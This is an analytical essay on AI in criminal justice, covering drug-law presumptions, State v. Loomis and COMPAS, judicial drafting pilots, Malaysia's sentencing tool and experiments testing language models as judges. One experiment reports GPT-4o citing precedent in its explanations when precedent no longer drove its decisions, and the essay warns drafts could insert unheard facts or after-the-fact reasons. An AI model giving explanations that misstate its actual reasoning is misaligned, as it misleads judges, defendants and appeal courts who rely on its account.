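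In 1998, the Federal Court refused to let prosecutors use the result of the first presumption to trigger the second. The second applies only to someone "found" in possession of a drug, which requires a finding based on evidence, whereas under the first a person is "deemed" to possess it. Parliament responded in 2014 with section 37A, which allowed prosecutors to combine the two. After that, prosecutors could make a trafficking case against a woman by proving that she had control of a bag and how much the drugs hidden in it weighed, and she then had to disprove that case.

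She had to prove her account on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely true than not. If she persuaded the judge that there was a 40% chance she knew nothing about the drugs, the court would still have to convict her, even though that chance amounts to a reasonable doubt.

On 5 April 2019 the judges unanimously struck down section 37A. They accepted that fighting drug trafficking was important enough to justify some limit on the presumption of innocence, and that easier convictions were at least arguably connected to that aim. But they found that the law went too far, because it shifted the burden of proof on possession, knowledge and trafficking all at once in cases with the heaviest penalties, and because Parliament might have achieved its aim by less damaging means.

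The court recognised that weight is good evidence on some points. Someone who knowingly carries far more of a drug than one person could use is probably not planning to use it all. But the weight of a hidden packet is little evidence of whether the carrier knew it was there. Careful concealment is also ambiguous, since a packet can be hidden from the courier as well as from customs officers. Under the stacked presumptions, evidence of what the drugs were for helped convict people whose knowledge was the main issue in dispute.

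The ruling was narrow and left both presumptions in place, because neither woman had challenged the use of one on its own. The court found beyond reasonable doubt that the women possessed the drugs, and it replaced their trafficking convictions with convictions for possession. Prommatat's death sentence became 15 years in prison, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Drug dealers could go from death row to jail after apex court* (2019). Other courts have reached different results. The Singapore High Court (2022) dismissed a challenge by death row prisoners to a similar "presumption upon presumption". In Barbados, a judge struck down a section that made the accused disprove the mental element of drug offences, according to Nation News' *Judge removes ‘burden of proof’*.

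Drafting software could bring the Malaysian double presumption back without anyone noticing. Judgments from 2014 to 2019 applied it openly. One published by Malaysia Legal Resources records that the trial judge relied on section 37A to use both presumptions against a man with more than 50 grams of methamphetamine. The law allowed this at the time, and a model trained on such judgments would learn the pattern. It might then write that the accused "was in possession of 2,556.4 grams" and that she is presumed to have been trafficking because this exceeds 50 grams.

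The wording of that sentence looks correct, but it does not show whether the court established possession by evidence or by the first presumption, which determines whether the reasoning is lawful. A search for "section 37A" would find nothing. To catch the error, the court would need to have the software mark every fact as proved, admitted or presumed, and then check the marks.

The same thing could happen in a country with no such presumptions. A draft might treat drugs in a man's flat as proof that he possessed them, and their weight as proof that he intended to sell them. The software would in effect have created presumptions that the legislature had not passed.

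### Being heard and testing the evidence

An accused person must have access to the evidence and enough time to prepare a defence. According to the UN committee, that evidence includes everything the prosecution plans to use and anything that could help the defence. American courts have a related rule about information that the judge receives from other sources. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the lawyers had not seen in full. The US Supreme Court's lead opinion held that this denied due process because the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences, observing that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about him.

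A language model can introduce this kind of information without anyone intending it. In the invented case of the man with 6 grams of methamphetamine, who says he buys in bulk to save money, the draft might say that a typical user takes a tenth of a gram at a time, so 6 grams would be 60 doses. No witness gave that figure. If an expert had, the defence could have asked about tolerance, how much regular users take and how long people keep a supply. The figure might be roughly right, but the accused would first see it in the judgment that convicts him.

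Software could also make a court more likely to listen to the defence. It could list every point the defence raised alongside the passage of the judgment that addresses it, so that a denial the court had ignored would quickly show up. It could also give an accused person who does not speak the court's language a translation of the file to check with an interpreter. That might have helped Atenza and Prommatat, both foreigners facing a possible death sentence, more than a better-written judgment.

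### Reasons and appeal

According to the UN committee, a court must normally publish its judgment, including the essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning, even when it has good grounds to exclude the public from the trial. Reasons also protect the presumption of innocence. In its decision in the Greek case *Karakasidis*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that a conviction without sufficient reasons may raise a problem with the principle that the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. According to legalblog.ie's summary of the same court's rulings, a court must state its grounds clearly enough for the accused to use any right of appeal. If the full judgment is not ready before the deadline, the accused must still receive enough information to decide whether to appeal.

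Drafting software could make hearings fairer by helping judges explain their decisions. With such a tool, the Taichung judge who convicted a man despite his denial could have set out in a few minutes why the court rejected the denial and which evidence contradicted it. The man would then have had specific reasons to challenge on appeal.

The risk is that a judgment gives full, well-organised reasons that did not lead anyone to the verdict. An appeal court would then review an argument the software wrote afterwards and would not see the judge's actual reason, which might be a bad one. The covenant gives everyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher court review the case. That review would also be less useful if the higher court used the same model to summarise the file, because the model could well omit the same facts again.

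### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling on secret software in criminal justice concerns a risk score. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. An official prepared a background report to help the judge choose a sentence. It included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. All of Loomis's scores were high.

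The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this denied him a sentence based on accurate information, that his score was based on the behaviour of a group, and that it took account of his sex. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

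The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It distinguished his case from *Gardner* because he and the trial judge had seen the same report. He could dispute the scores and check the 21 answers listed with them, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12). The court accepted group data as one factor among several and found that taking account of sex made the predictions more accurate. The trial judge had also later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

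The court did limit future use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Nor can a score be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers the scores must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing them must also carry five written warnings:

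- the company has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet checked the tool's accuracy on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

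Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also noted that the court had refused to accept a brief from the company behind COMPAS, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers.

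The limits are hard to reconcile with Loomis's case. The trial judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation, which is very close to using it to decide whether to imprison him. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the judge's later assurance that the assessment had made no difference. The judge was probably sincere, but people are bad at identifying what influenced their decisions.

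A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the warnings would achieve little. The warnings mention "questions" about minority offenders but do not convey how strong the criticism is. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The warnings also do not show a judge how much to discount a score, and the judge may still anchor on it. The comment suggested excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting them until more studies exist. Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, observed that Loomis knew his score but not how it was calculated. The commentary *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court misapplied precedent and offered only warning labels.

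The evidence on COMPAS was more mixed than its critics sometimes suggest. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory, while a 2007 review for California found little evidence that it predicted reoffending. The Wisconsin court also fairly noted that, without such tools, judges often rely on intuition, which the accused cannot inspect either.

### From a risk score to a written draft

*Loomis* gives limited support to courts that want AI to draft convictions. The defendant had already pleaded guilty, and Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The ruling therefore does not address whether a court may use machine-written text when deciding guilt.

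Several problems with COMPAS also apply to AI drafts. A company may keep a model's workings secret, and even its developers may be unable to explain why it wrote one sentence rather than another. Judges can anchor on a draft as they can on a risk score. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would be even less useful than the COMPAS warnings, because the judge would not know which sentence in a 40-sentence draft to doubt.

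The Wisconsin court's main safeguard, which is that the judge gives independent reasons, works badly for an AI-drafted judgment, however. A judge with a COMPAS score can set out those reasons beside it, and a reader can see whether they would be enough without the score. When software drafts the judgment, it also writes the reasons that are supposed to be independent. The judge's assurance that the result would have been the same without the draft is also weaker, unless the judge recorded a decision before opening it.

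In one respect, the accused may be better off with a draft than with a risk score. Nobody can tell which part of a score of eight out of ten is false, but a draft contains separate statements that the accused can check. For example, he knows whether he admitted owning the scales, and he can correct the draft if he sees it in time. He would have more trouble noticing what it leaves out. If nobody tells him that the draft exists, he can neither correct errors nor notice omissions, whereas Loomis could at least see his scores.

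蘇, a law professor at National Taiwan University, argued in May 2026 that adding AI to the sentencing information system used by Taiwan's courts may conflict with the constitutional principles of due process, equality and proportionate punishment. On this view, courts should not treat the change as merely a technical upgrade.

### The Learned Hand pilots

In February 2026, Los Angeles County's Superior Court began testing a drafting tool that the company Learned Hand built from language models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, wants every judge to have an "AI clerk". In May, Mihalovich and Johnson reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool, mainly to research civil cases, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. In California's Riverside County, seven civil and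 probate attorneys had access but were not using it to draft rulings.

Documents that the two reporters obtained show that the Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in criminal cases. The contract covers motions to exclude evidence and motions for relief after a conviction. A motion to exclude evidence can decide a drug case, because the prosecution will usually fail if the judge excludes the drugs. The documents also show that Riverside officials suggested the company look at death penalty petitions and parole revocation, which have some of the largest paper records.

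Two judges who lead the criminal branch in Los Angeles also told colleagues in March that the tool could help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. A judge who attended said the software would generate tentative decisions for judges to consider, and feared that courts would not move past that first analysis. Klapper and the court's chief executive, David Slayton, denied any such plan, although a court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it. Slayton said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leadership was comfortable. As of May, the documents showed an intention to test criminal uses, but there was no sign that a judge had used the tool to decide a criminal case.

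Klapper argues that a court can test software for bias more easily than it can test a person. This is a good argument for publishing the tests, which the company had not done by May. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, was also uneasy about the criminal motions because he feared that a mistake could wrongly send someone to prison or let someone go free.

The two courts' policies require a judge to disclose AI use only if AI wrote the entire document. But judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit every draft before adopting it, according to Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. A judge who changes even one sentence would therefore seem not to have to disclose using AI. State rules only require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, Slayton told KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges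 Write Rulings* (2026). Both courts refused to tell Mihalovich and Johnson whether the people suing knew about the tests. The Los Angeles court said that it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, though the contract allows its use in live cases.

### What the accused should be told

Neither treaty mentions a right to know that a court used AI. The right to see evidence covers the prosecution's material and anything that helps the defence, and a judge's draft is not clearly either. The accused's best arguments rest on the appearance of impartiality and on *Gardner*. The accused should be able to answer any fact, figure or assessment that the software gave the judge before the decision, but has nothing to answer if the software only tidied the wording afterwards. The accused cannot tell which happened unless the court discloses how it used the software.

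If the accused knew that the court had used AI, they could ask how it was used. A list of the documents given to the software would show whether it had the defence's submissions or only the indictment. The instructions could reveal even more. An instruction to "write reasons for convicting" would suggest that the judge had already decided, while "assess whether he knew what was in the parcel" would show that the judge had asked the software to answer the central question. Comparing the draft with the final judgment would show what the judge changed.

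The main objection to disclosing drafts is that judges need to deliberate in secret. A judge who drafts a conviction, sees that the reasoning is flawed and acquits has done the job well. If the parties could read every abandoned version, they would fight appeals over discarded passages, and judges would become afraid to test ideas in writing. Courts also keep clerks' drafts private. Rob Oftring, the Los Angeles court's spokesman, compared the tool with the clerks and research attorneys who have long helped judges with summaries, analysis and drafting without replacing the judges' independent role.

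The secrecy of deliberation is a strong reason to keep a judge's edits and private notes confidential. It is a much weaker reason to hide that the court used AI, or which documents went into the software, since neither reveals what the judge was thinking. It has also never entitled a judge to use secret evidence. In *Gardner*, the judge used an undisclosed report while deliberating, but the information in it still had to be open to challenge.

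A workable rule would probably require every judgment to state whether the court used AI and, if so, which tool it was, what it did and which documents it received. For a guilty plea to possessing two small bags of drugs, that could take one line. Before giving judgment, the court would also have to show the parties any fact or figure that the software had brought in from outside the file, and any assessment of the evidence that it gave the judge before the decision. The instructions to the software and the original draft could stay sealed unless the accused gave an appeal court a concrete reason to open them, such as a confession in the judgment that appears nowhere in the file. Courts would have to keep the draft at least until the time for appeal had run out, so that the accused could still ask for it.

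## Consistency between sentences

Knowing how a court used AI helps an accused person challenge a judgment, but checking whether the court treats people alike requires comparing many judgments. Courts that adopt sentencing software usually give consistency as the main reason, and they can mean three things by it.

Repeatability means that the same input produces the same output. If a clerk enters the same file on Monday and again on Friday, the recommended prison term should not change. Parity means that people in similar cases receive similar penalties and people in different cases receive different ones. Consistent reasoning means that a court applies the same reasons from case to case. If an early confession shortens one defendant's sentence, it should also shorten the next defendant's, unless the judge can explain why not.

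Sentences can be consistent in one way but not in others. A program that recommended twelve months for everyone would be repeatable, but it would treat a first-time user with a trace of powder like a repeat offender with a bagful. Two men with identical records might also each get seven months for different reasons. One judge might punish the relapse, while the other ignored it and punished a lie to the police. A third man could not work out from those two sentences what would count against him.

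### How a consistent sentence can be wrong

Statisticians split error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the difference between the average sentence and the right one. Variance measures how widely the sentences spread around their average and equals the standard deviation squared.

Suppose nine months is the right sentence for a group of identical possession cases. Half the judges give seven months and half give eleven. Their average is nine, so their bias is zero. The standard deviation is two months, which makes their average squared error 4. Software that always recommends twelve months has no variance, but its bias is three months, so its average squared error is 9. It is more consistent than the judges, but its sentences are further from the right one. If it always recommended ten months, its average squared error would be 1, lower than the judges'.

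But judges can follow a recommendation only partway. If each judge moved halfway towards the twelve months, the sentences would become nine and a half and eleven and a half months. The bias would be a month and a half, the standard deviation one month, and the error 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, which is lower than the judges' error without the tool. In this example, a tool that is too harsh still reduces the error as long as judges move less than about 62% of the way towards its recommendation. On average, though, people would serve an extra month and a half, which is hard to see from the squared error.

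Bias is also harder to notice than variance. Someone who gets eleven months can point to people who got seven, but if everyone gets twelve, there is no lighter sentence to point to. Nobody can look up the right sentence, so a court can measure how much its sentences vary but not how far their average is from what it should be. A tool that made every sentence equally excessive would therefore appear to work well, because the sentences would no longer vary.

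Human judges do decide similar cases differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined decisions on whether to release defendants on a personal bond. Most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of the similar cases they heard. When similar cases went to two different judges, the judges agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Similar cases are not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified, but probably not all of them.

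A drug defendant's sentence can also depend on which judge hears the case. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes research by Green and Winik on 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. The courts assigned judges at random, and some judges were more inclined than others to give long sentences. Green and Winik could therefore treat the assignment of judges as an experiment on whether prison affects reoffending.

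*Seeing Eye to AI*, a law dissertation from New Zealand, describes the philosopher Vincent Chiao's argument that software could narrow this spread (Mohd Nizam, 2021). Judges may differ partly because they do not know what their colleagues have done in similar cases. A program could show them the usual sentence and the range around it, and they would have to give reasons for departing from it. Chiao bases this on a thought experiment, but a court in Malaysia had already begun trying something similar.

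### Malaysia's tool and its first cases

On 19 February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, consulted a tool that recommends sentences before sentencing two defendants who had pleaded guilty. Ker (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time*, reported that the tool recommended ten months for one, who received twelve, and nine months for the other, who received nine. According to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020), the tool was meant to make sentences more consistent and at the time covered only drug possession and rape.

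Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, built the tool, later known as AICOS, with the courts of Sabah and Sarawak. Members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the work took about six months. For inputs, they chose the factors that lawyers plead most often in drug possession cases. The system compares each new case with cases from 2014 to 2019.

Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists the inputs as employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. "Past acquittals" may be an error for "past convictions", since an acquittal should leave a person no worse off than if they had never been charged. The University of Oxford's *Malaysia* (2026) lists the inputs for the later version in Peninsular Malaysia as age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity.

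The magistrate receives statistics as well as a recommendation. In The Star's *Justice backed by AI*, Roger Chin, a lawyer in Sabah, gave the example of an accused aged 24 with two children, for whom the screen might show that 80% of similar cases ended in a fine and a prison term within a certain range. The magistrate consults these figures after hearing the accused's mitigation, then looks at the facts again and chooses the sentence.

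Published details exist for only a few cases. The University of Oxford describes three of the four cases in this table, and the fourth is Ker's second case from the first day.

| Case | Offence | The tool's recommendation | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis*, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months, which the High Court later reduced |
| Second case, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Drug possession | 9 months | 9 months |
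| *Adrian Kheung*, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit*, Sandakan, 2025 | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months, which the High Court upheld |

*Sukerdi* involved seven times as much methamphetamine as *Denis*, but the tool recommended ten months in both cases. That might be reasonable, because both amounts are tiny and the two men may have had different records. Or drug weight might have very little effect on the tool's recommendation when the amounts are this small. The accused could not find out which, because the model is confidential, as COMPAS was in *Loomis*.

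The two extra months in *Denis* raise a problem of consistent reasoning. The magistrate added them to deter other people. But the recommended ten months came from past sentences, and the magistrates who passed those had presumably considered deterrence too. If so, the magistrate in *Denis* counted deterrence twice. A judge who adjusts a recommendation needs to know which factors it already includes, and a single number doesn't show them.

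### Did sentences become more consistent?

BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* gives the best available figure. It reports that a study by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, found that judges followed the recommended sentence in a third of the cases. Some went lower because of mitigating factors, and others went higher because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent.

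Magistrates departed from the recommendation in two-thirds of cases, which is fairly good evidence against the fear that they would approve whatever appeared on the screen. But it weakens the claim that the tool makes sentences consistent. The tool's defenders say both that judges remain entirely free and that sentences will converge, yet the more freely judges depart, the less sentences can converge. Sentences could still have converged a little in those cases, because a magistrate who departs may end up closer to the recommendation than before. Comparing the spread of sentences before and after February 2020 would show whether they did, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

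The Khazanah researchers also thought five years of data was rather little. Simon Siah, a lawyer in Sarawak, told The Star that the courts should update it more often.

### Hamid Ismail's objection

Hamid Ismail, who defended the man sentenced to twelve months, argued that using the tool breached Article 5(1) of Malaysia's constitution, which forbids taking away anyone's liberty except in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), which guarantees equality before the law. He also told BusinessLIVE that the criminal procedure code makes no provision for AI, that the recommended sentence was too harsh and that young magistrates might treat the tool "like a senior judge". BusinessLIVE reported that the judge followed the recommendation, but other reports say the tool recommended ten months and the judge imposed twelve.

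David Wong, then the chief judge for Sabah and Sarawak, responded that only a court could decide whether the tool was constitutional, and he expected constitutional challenges. Abang Iskandar, who later held the post, said the tool's recommendation does not bind judges and has never compromised their discretion. Chin thought it was better for junior judges to rely on the tool than on gut feeling or personal bias.

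Wong also saw a benefit for the accused, who had learned the likely sentence and could then decide whether to keep his guilty plea. That would be a real improvement over pleading without knowing the likely sentence. But if the likely sentence was the ten months shown on the screen, the man kept his plea based on a figure that turned out to be two months too low.

The liberty argument looks hard to win while the recommendation remains optional, because the law gives magistrates the power to sentence and they have always looked at past cases. The lack of access to the software is a stronger complaint. When a prosecutor cites an earlier case, the defence can read it and explain why it is different, but The Star reported that neither lawyers nor the public could use the software. Foong Cheng Leong, of the Malaysian Bar Council, wanted them to see the recommended sentence before going to court.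 The AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the judiciary planned to own the model in future so that defendants could see how it works.

No court appears to have ruled on the constitutional question. The High Court shortened the sentence in *Denis* without explaining why, so the decision does not show whether the tool was at fault. In *Sukerdi*, the accused argued that the recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court found that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant, and it upheld the ten-month sentence. An appeal court that reviews only the magistrate's reasoning may never have to examine the tool.

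The tool has spread anyway. Courts in Kuala Lumpur began testing it in mid-2021 for about 20 types of crime, and the Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines. The tests ended in April 2022. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) described the tool's gradual introduction across Peninsular Malaysia. According to the University of Oxford, courts in several states had begun using such tools by July 2026, with no compulsory training for users.

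### Hong Kong's predictor and its guidelines

The University of Hong Kong's drug-trafficking predictor also uses past judgments, but within a framework supplied by legal experts. According to the HKU Bulletin, the experts first set out the sentencing guidelines' starting points for each type and weight of drug, the usual aggravating and mitigating factors, the discount for a guilty plea and the rules for cases with several drugs. A neural network, a program that adjusts its own calculations to fit examples, then processed about 3,000 judgments from 1998 to 2019 to estimate how many months each factor adds or removes. The predictor covers eight drugs, breaks its prediction down by factor and retrieves similar cases where it finds any.

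The guidelines make mistakes easier to find. In a hypothetical case, the starting point is 60 months, an aggravating factor adds 6, and a guilty plea takes off a third, leaving 44 months. If the predictor returns 50, a lawyer can check each step and may find that it applied too small a discount. A recommendation based only on the outcomes of similar cases has no such steps to check.

Guidelines also provide part of the outside standard for measuring bias that the error formula lacks. A court can compare the software's starting points with the published ones, even if nobody can say what the perfect final sentence would be. The guideline itself may be unfair. If it depends mainly on drug weight, a hired courier and the organiser who hired him have the same starting point, and any difference between their sentences has to come from the adjustments, where the software relies on past judgments.

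The HKU Bulletin reports that people consulted the predictor about 50 times a day, but gives no accuracy figure. The team built it with a youth organisation whose social workers need to explain likely penalties to young people. A wrong answer could badly mislead a teenager, but it would not set the sentence. A court would need to know how often the predictor is wrong, by how many months and for which defendants.

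### How old disparities survive

Mohd Nizam defines accuracy as agreement with past sentences, while acknowledging that human judges have flaws. A program that was perfectly accurate in this sense would reproduce every unjustified difference between those sentences.

Some of these differences are regional. *The Judge Variable* (2025) discusses an earlier model that predicted court outcomes with 65% accuracy from the identity of the judges alone. It also describes "virtual judges", models trained on Chinese criminal cases, which learned the sentencing patterns and biases of their regions. Malaysia has applied one region's pattern to another, since the recommendations in Peninsular Malaysia are based on sentences passed in Sabah and Sarawak. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur who follows them may sentence more like magistrates in Sabah and less like a colleague in the same courthouse who does not.

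Deleting a sensitive variable does not necessarily remove its effect. Sarawak Information Systems removed race from the Malaysian tool but kept other variables that may be linked to it. Suppose past courts gave one ethnic group twelve months and another eight for the same conduct, and the first group made up 90% of labourers and 10% of office workers, with the second group making up the rest. Software that uses occupation but not race would recommend 11.6 months for labourers and 8.4 for office workers. Most of the four-month gap between ethnic groups would reappear as a gap between occupations, even though the developers could truthfully say that the software does not use race.

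Threshold quantities cause a different problem. Taiwan, for example, has a six-month minimum sentence for 20 grams or more of pure methamphetamine. Suppose people with 15 grams have typically received three months and people with 25 grams eight months. A program that draws a straight line between them would recommend about five and a half months for both 19.9 and 20.1 grams, which is below the legal minimum for 20.1 grams. A program that considered only whether the amount reached 20 grams might instead recommend three months for 19.9 grams and eight for 20.1. Both sentences would be lawful, but they would be very different for almost the same amount of drug. A judge could reduce the gap by giving five months for 19.9 grams and six for 20.1.

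It is harder to notice when the software ignores mitigating circumstances. In a hypothetical set of ten past cases with the same drug, weight and record, eight people received twelve months each, and two received six because they were the only carers for a sick parent. If the database doesn't record caring responsibilities, software that averages past sentences will recommend 10.8 months for everyone. The next carer's recommended sentence will be almost five months too long, and everyone else's will be slightly too short. The judges had a good reason for the shorter sentences, but in the data the difference looks like inconsistency.

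The Malaysian courts say that a magistrate can depart from the recommendation for any factor the system lacks, and that the system will take in more factors over time. Choosing the factors that lawyers plead most often makes sense for a first version, but it leaves out the unusual circumstances that most need attention. Foong contrasted stealing milk powder for a starving child with stealing a phone to sell online. This method also depends on somebody having pleaded the factors, which an accused person without a lawyer may not know to do. Chiao hopes that the software will learn from judges' departures, but it can learn only from what the court records. If a judge gives a carer six months and the system stores only the length of the sentence, the next version will treat it as an unexplained lenient sentence.

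### Language models as judges

A language model can take in the whole file, so nobody has to decide in advance which fields to include, and the model could use the carer's circumstances. It is less clear whether it would give them the right weight. The best-known experiments have instead tested whether a model can ignore facts that should not count.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A military commander was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was specifically directed at the crimes. An earlier ruling supported upholding the conviction in half the versions and overturning it in the other half. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed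 the tribunal, a difference that the experimenters treated as legally irrelevant to guilt. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment and the earlier ruling were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written.

When the earlier ruling supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 25 out of 25 times for the sympathetic defendant and 24 out of 25 times for the unsympathetic one. Only 40% of the judges upheld it for the sympathetic defendant, while all of them did for the unsympathetic one. The judges seem to have responded to the defendant, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Like a group of law students in an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-4o responded to the law. The judges' percentages are imprecise because only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case.

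Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by legal rules and disregards sympathy and policy. It was not a very strict formalist, though, because it still upheld the conviction roughly three-quarters of the time when the earlier ruling pointed towards overturning it. That ruling was persuasive, not binding, and the judges upheld the conviction even more often. Still, a tendency to uphold convictions would matter a great deal in a tool for criminal courts.

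The most worrying result for consistent reasoning came from a follow-up in which Posner and Saran told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of the earlier ruling disappeared. The model nevertheless cited precedent in 89% of its explanations, so a reader would have thought that precedent was deciding the cases. *Beyond black boxes and biases* describes a related difficulty in sentencing, where AI weighs all the elements at once in an opaque way, so people struggle to assess or challenge the result.

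GPT-4o is now several generations old. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5. The case, which 61 federal judges had already decided, concerned which state's law should apply to a car accident. They varied where the accident happened, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the law was a rule, which dictates the answer, or a standard, which leaves room for judgment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, significantly more often than the judges.

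Models can evidently apply a legal test to given facts more reliably than many judges. In a drug case, this would help with questions such as whether 21 grams exceeds the threshold or whether an offence allows a summary procedure. Sentencing is different because remorse, dependence and family duties are legally relevant to it. In the follow-up, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as not offsetting the seriousness of the crimes. That reasoning is sound on guilt, but a judge who applied it to a penalty would fail to weigh the defendant's personal circumstances, which is a large part of sentencing.

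### Changing who the defendant is

In another group of experiments, researchers change a fact that should not affect the sentence and check whether it does. For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese judgments by changing details such as the defendant's sex, wealth or household registration, or the level of the court. They then asked 16 language models for sentences. They left out cases where the changed detail is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case.

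Changing an irrelevant detail altered the models' output more than 15% of the time on average, with their randomness setting at zero. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer an identical question differently even at that setting. To separate random changes from bias, Hu and colleagues tested whether sentences moved in a particular direction. They examined 96 changes of detail for each model, of which about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Fourteen of the 15 models had clearly more significant results than chance would explain. The biases tended to match those that earlier research had found in real courts, with lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people with rural registration.

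The models that came closest to the real sentences were also more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' biases along with their penalties. Models with more random outputs showed fewer biases, probably because the randomness hid them. If a court made such a model's outputs more consistent, it might therefore reveal an existing bias and wrongly conclude that the change had caused it.

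None of these models was fit to set a sentence, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But Hu and colleagues found no improvement in newer models among those they tested, and a more capable model may not be fairer.

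*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on 300 short case descriptions based on the charges, ages and earlier offences of real American defendants. For every type of bias tested, irrelevant cues changed decisions more often in these cases than in invented criminal cases. The comparison is imperfect because the results for invented cases were pooled from 11 models. Still, a court that tests its software only on invented cases may well get a reassuring result that does not hold for real ones.

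### A test for drug cases

No published experiment seems to have put the same drug file to a language model many times and then changed the wording and the defendant's identity. A court could run one cheaply. To measure repeatability, it could ask the model for a sentence 20 times in each of 50 old possession cases. It could then reword each file without changing the facts, for example by putting the defendant's explanation before the search report, and finally change only the defendant's name, sex or nationality. The sentences should stay almost the same throughout.

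Software that always recommends twelve months would pass all of those tests, so the court would also have to test changes to facts that should matter. Moving the pure weight of the drug across a legal threshold should change the offence. Adding a sick parent or a place in a treatment programme should usually shorten the sentence, and by a similar amount in each file. Judges would have to agree beforehand on which changes count and roughly how much. Reaching that agreement might be the most useful part of the exercise, even if the court never bought the software.

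### Equality and proportion in Taiwan

Taiwan is considering these questions because its courts already have a sentencing information system, and the second generation adds AI. 蘇, the law professor who has questioned whether this is constitutional, distinguishes two ways technology affects courts. Sometimes it only makes an existing aim easier or harder to achieve. Fake video, for example, makes evidence harder to authenticate, and courts can respond with stricter checks. In other cases it forces courts to reconsider what a constitutional principle means. 蘇 puts AI-assisted sentencing in the second group and urges particular caution.

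Parity requires a court to decide which differences between people matter, but a system based on past cases can only consider the differences its designers recorded. It treats a carer and a person with no dependants as equal when its database does not record dependants. Supporters of the system can reply that equality is also their best argument, because without the system a person's sentence can depend on which judge is free, which is also unequal treatment.

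The objection from proportionate punishment is harder to answer. This principle requires the penalty to fit the seriousness of the offence and the offender's guilt. The average of 500 other sentences is evidence of what judges usually consider fitting, but it cannot establish what this defendant deserves. If the usual sentence for possession was too harsh, the next defendant to receive it would be treated the same as others but still punished disproportionately. In the arithmetic above, that defendant gets twelve months when nine would have been right.

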